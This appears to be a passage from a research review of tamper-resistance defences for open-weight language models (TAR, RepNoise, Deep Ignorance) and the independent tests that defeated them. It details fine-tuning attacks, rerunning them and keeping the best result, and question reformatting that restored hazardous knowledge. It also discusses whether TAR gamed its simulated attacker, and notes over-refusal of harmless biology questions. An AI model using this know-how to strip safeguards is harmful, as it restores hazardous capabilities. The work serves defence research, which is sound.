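The safeguard lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 points on average. Putting less weight on the outer loss made this drop smaller, and the biosecurity model kept a general-knowledge score of 62.5%, but its hazardous-knowledge score after attacks rose to 39.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous-knowledge score by only two points.

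TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%).

### The durability evaluation and the reply

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model five times each, using the original code but reshuffling the fine-tuning data for each run. The original paper had reported that two of these 1,000-step attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so security depends on the best run.

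Small changes to the fine-tuning settings also made a large difference, and resistance often did not carry over to settings unlike the simulated ones. Qi and colleagues found similar problems in RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. They also object to averaging over attacks, because most attacks in the original evaluation were variations on one procedure and the average gave little weight to the few that worked best.

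Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response. They traced part of the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so every data order in their tests had also occurred in training. After fixing this, they confirmed that resistance varied between runs at 1,000 steps, but found it consistent for the first 500 steps in nearly all attacks. The table shows their revised results, which average three runs of each attack.

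They also corrected a mistake in the training data, which had included hazardous material among the texts meant to preserve general abilities. Qi and colleagues had found that just changing the format of the questions raised the first model's score from about 25% to over 45%. The retrained model no longer had this weakness, but Qi and colleagues reported that it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

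The reply is candid, and it leaves a narrower claim, that TAR makes many fine-tuning runs of a few hundred steps less effective. The evidence does not show that TAR resists a determined attacker over thousands of steps, though the paper's abstract still claims it does.

### Later methods and tests

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for attacks that work. They tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, including TAR and latent adversarial training. For each combination of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test concerns refusals, where TAR had been weak from the start, so it provides less evidence about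 restricting knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which compared the claims of defence papers with independent tests. The papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the most that other researchers had confirmed was several hundred.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a method with no simulated attacker, which removes hazardous texts from the data before a model's initial training so that the model never learns the material. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, which appears to be more than any earlier work had tested. The comparison is rough, because models, data and batch sizes differ between papers. The models cannot have gained this resistance by exploiting an attacker's predictable reaction, because their training included no attacker. The method can withhold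 facts, but it has no obvious way to prevent harmful uses of general skills.

Testing a model only before and after fine-tuning can miss how its resistance fails. *TamperTest* monitors the model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and condenses the resulting curve into a single number, the tamper resistance integral. The curve would reveal a model that only delays the attacker. The integral could still hide this if strong early resistance offsets a later collapse, so it seems wise to publish the curve as well.

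Open models also need protection against attacks other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without changing any weights, which takes much less effort. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) derives fundamental limits on safeguards that work by slowing an attacker's training, and suggests that cryptographic methods and changes to the architecture are more promising.

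### Gaming the simulation or simulating too little

TAR's failures, like R2D2's weakness to PAIR, could come from gaming or from too narrow a range of training attacks. If the model gamed its attacker, it learned to disrupt the particular training runs it faced, and better-run fine-tuning on the same data would have removed the safeguards.

Several observations suggest gaming. When Qi and colleagues examined attacks that TAR had resisted, they found extremely large gradients in the first few steps, followed by a spike in the attacker's loss. They suspect that the resulting updates damage the model and that TAR's resistance may depend on this instability. Consistent with that, Tamirisa and colleagues report that when the hazardous score stayed low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too.

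A toy case shows how a defender could arrive at such a state even with a stop-gradient. The attacker trains a single weight w, starting from 1, and the model has the harmful skill at w = 0. The attacker's loss is ½hw², the step size is 0.1, and the defender chooses h to keep the loss high. Each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.1h. At h = 15, four steps bring w to 0.06, so the attack nearly succeeds. At h = 25, every step overshoots by more than the last, and after four steps w is 5.1 and the loss has risen from 12.5 to 320. The skill is still at w = 0, where an attacker with other settings could reach it. The direct term for h, with w fixed at its final value, is ½w². It is positive unless w lands exactly on 0, so it pushes the defender to raise h without any information about the attacker's reaction. TAR's entropy loss is bounded and rewards something different, so the toy case shows only that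 this route exists.

The scores also fit this reading. With the initial safeguard alone, attacks brought the biosecurity score to 61.6% on average. After the full TAR training, Qi and colleagues' best attack runs still exceeded 60%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average over 500-step attacks and the second comes from the best of several 1,000-step runs, but it gives little sign that the second stage made the strongest attacks much weaker.

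Other results suggest that the simulation was too narrow. An early version of TAR did badly against a kind of attack that its training had not included. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to the simulation cut the score after the 500-step version from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. RepNoise had similar weaknesses although its training objective involves no simulated fine-tuning, so this kind of fragility can evidently arise without a simulated attacker to exploit.

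Both explanations may be partly right. To separate them, a researcher could save copies of the model throughout TAR training and attack each copy in three ways. The first attack would be the simulated fine-tuning itself. The second would use the same data and number of steps, but with settings tuned for each copy, as in *TamperBench*. The third would also tune its settings, but use data and methods that the simulation left out. If the first attack gets weaker during training while the second stays as strong as before, the model is exploiting the attacker's fixed settings, and the simulation needs an attacker that adjusts them. If the first two get weaker and only the third stays strong, the simulation needs more varied data and methods. On a model small enough to differentiate through the inner loop, the researcher could repeat the experiment with the reaction term included and see whether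 the gap between the first two attacks grows.
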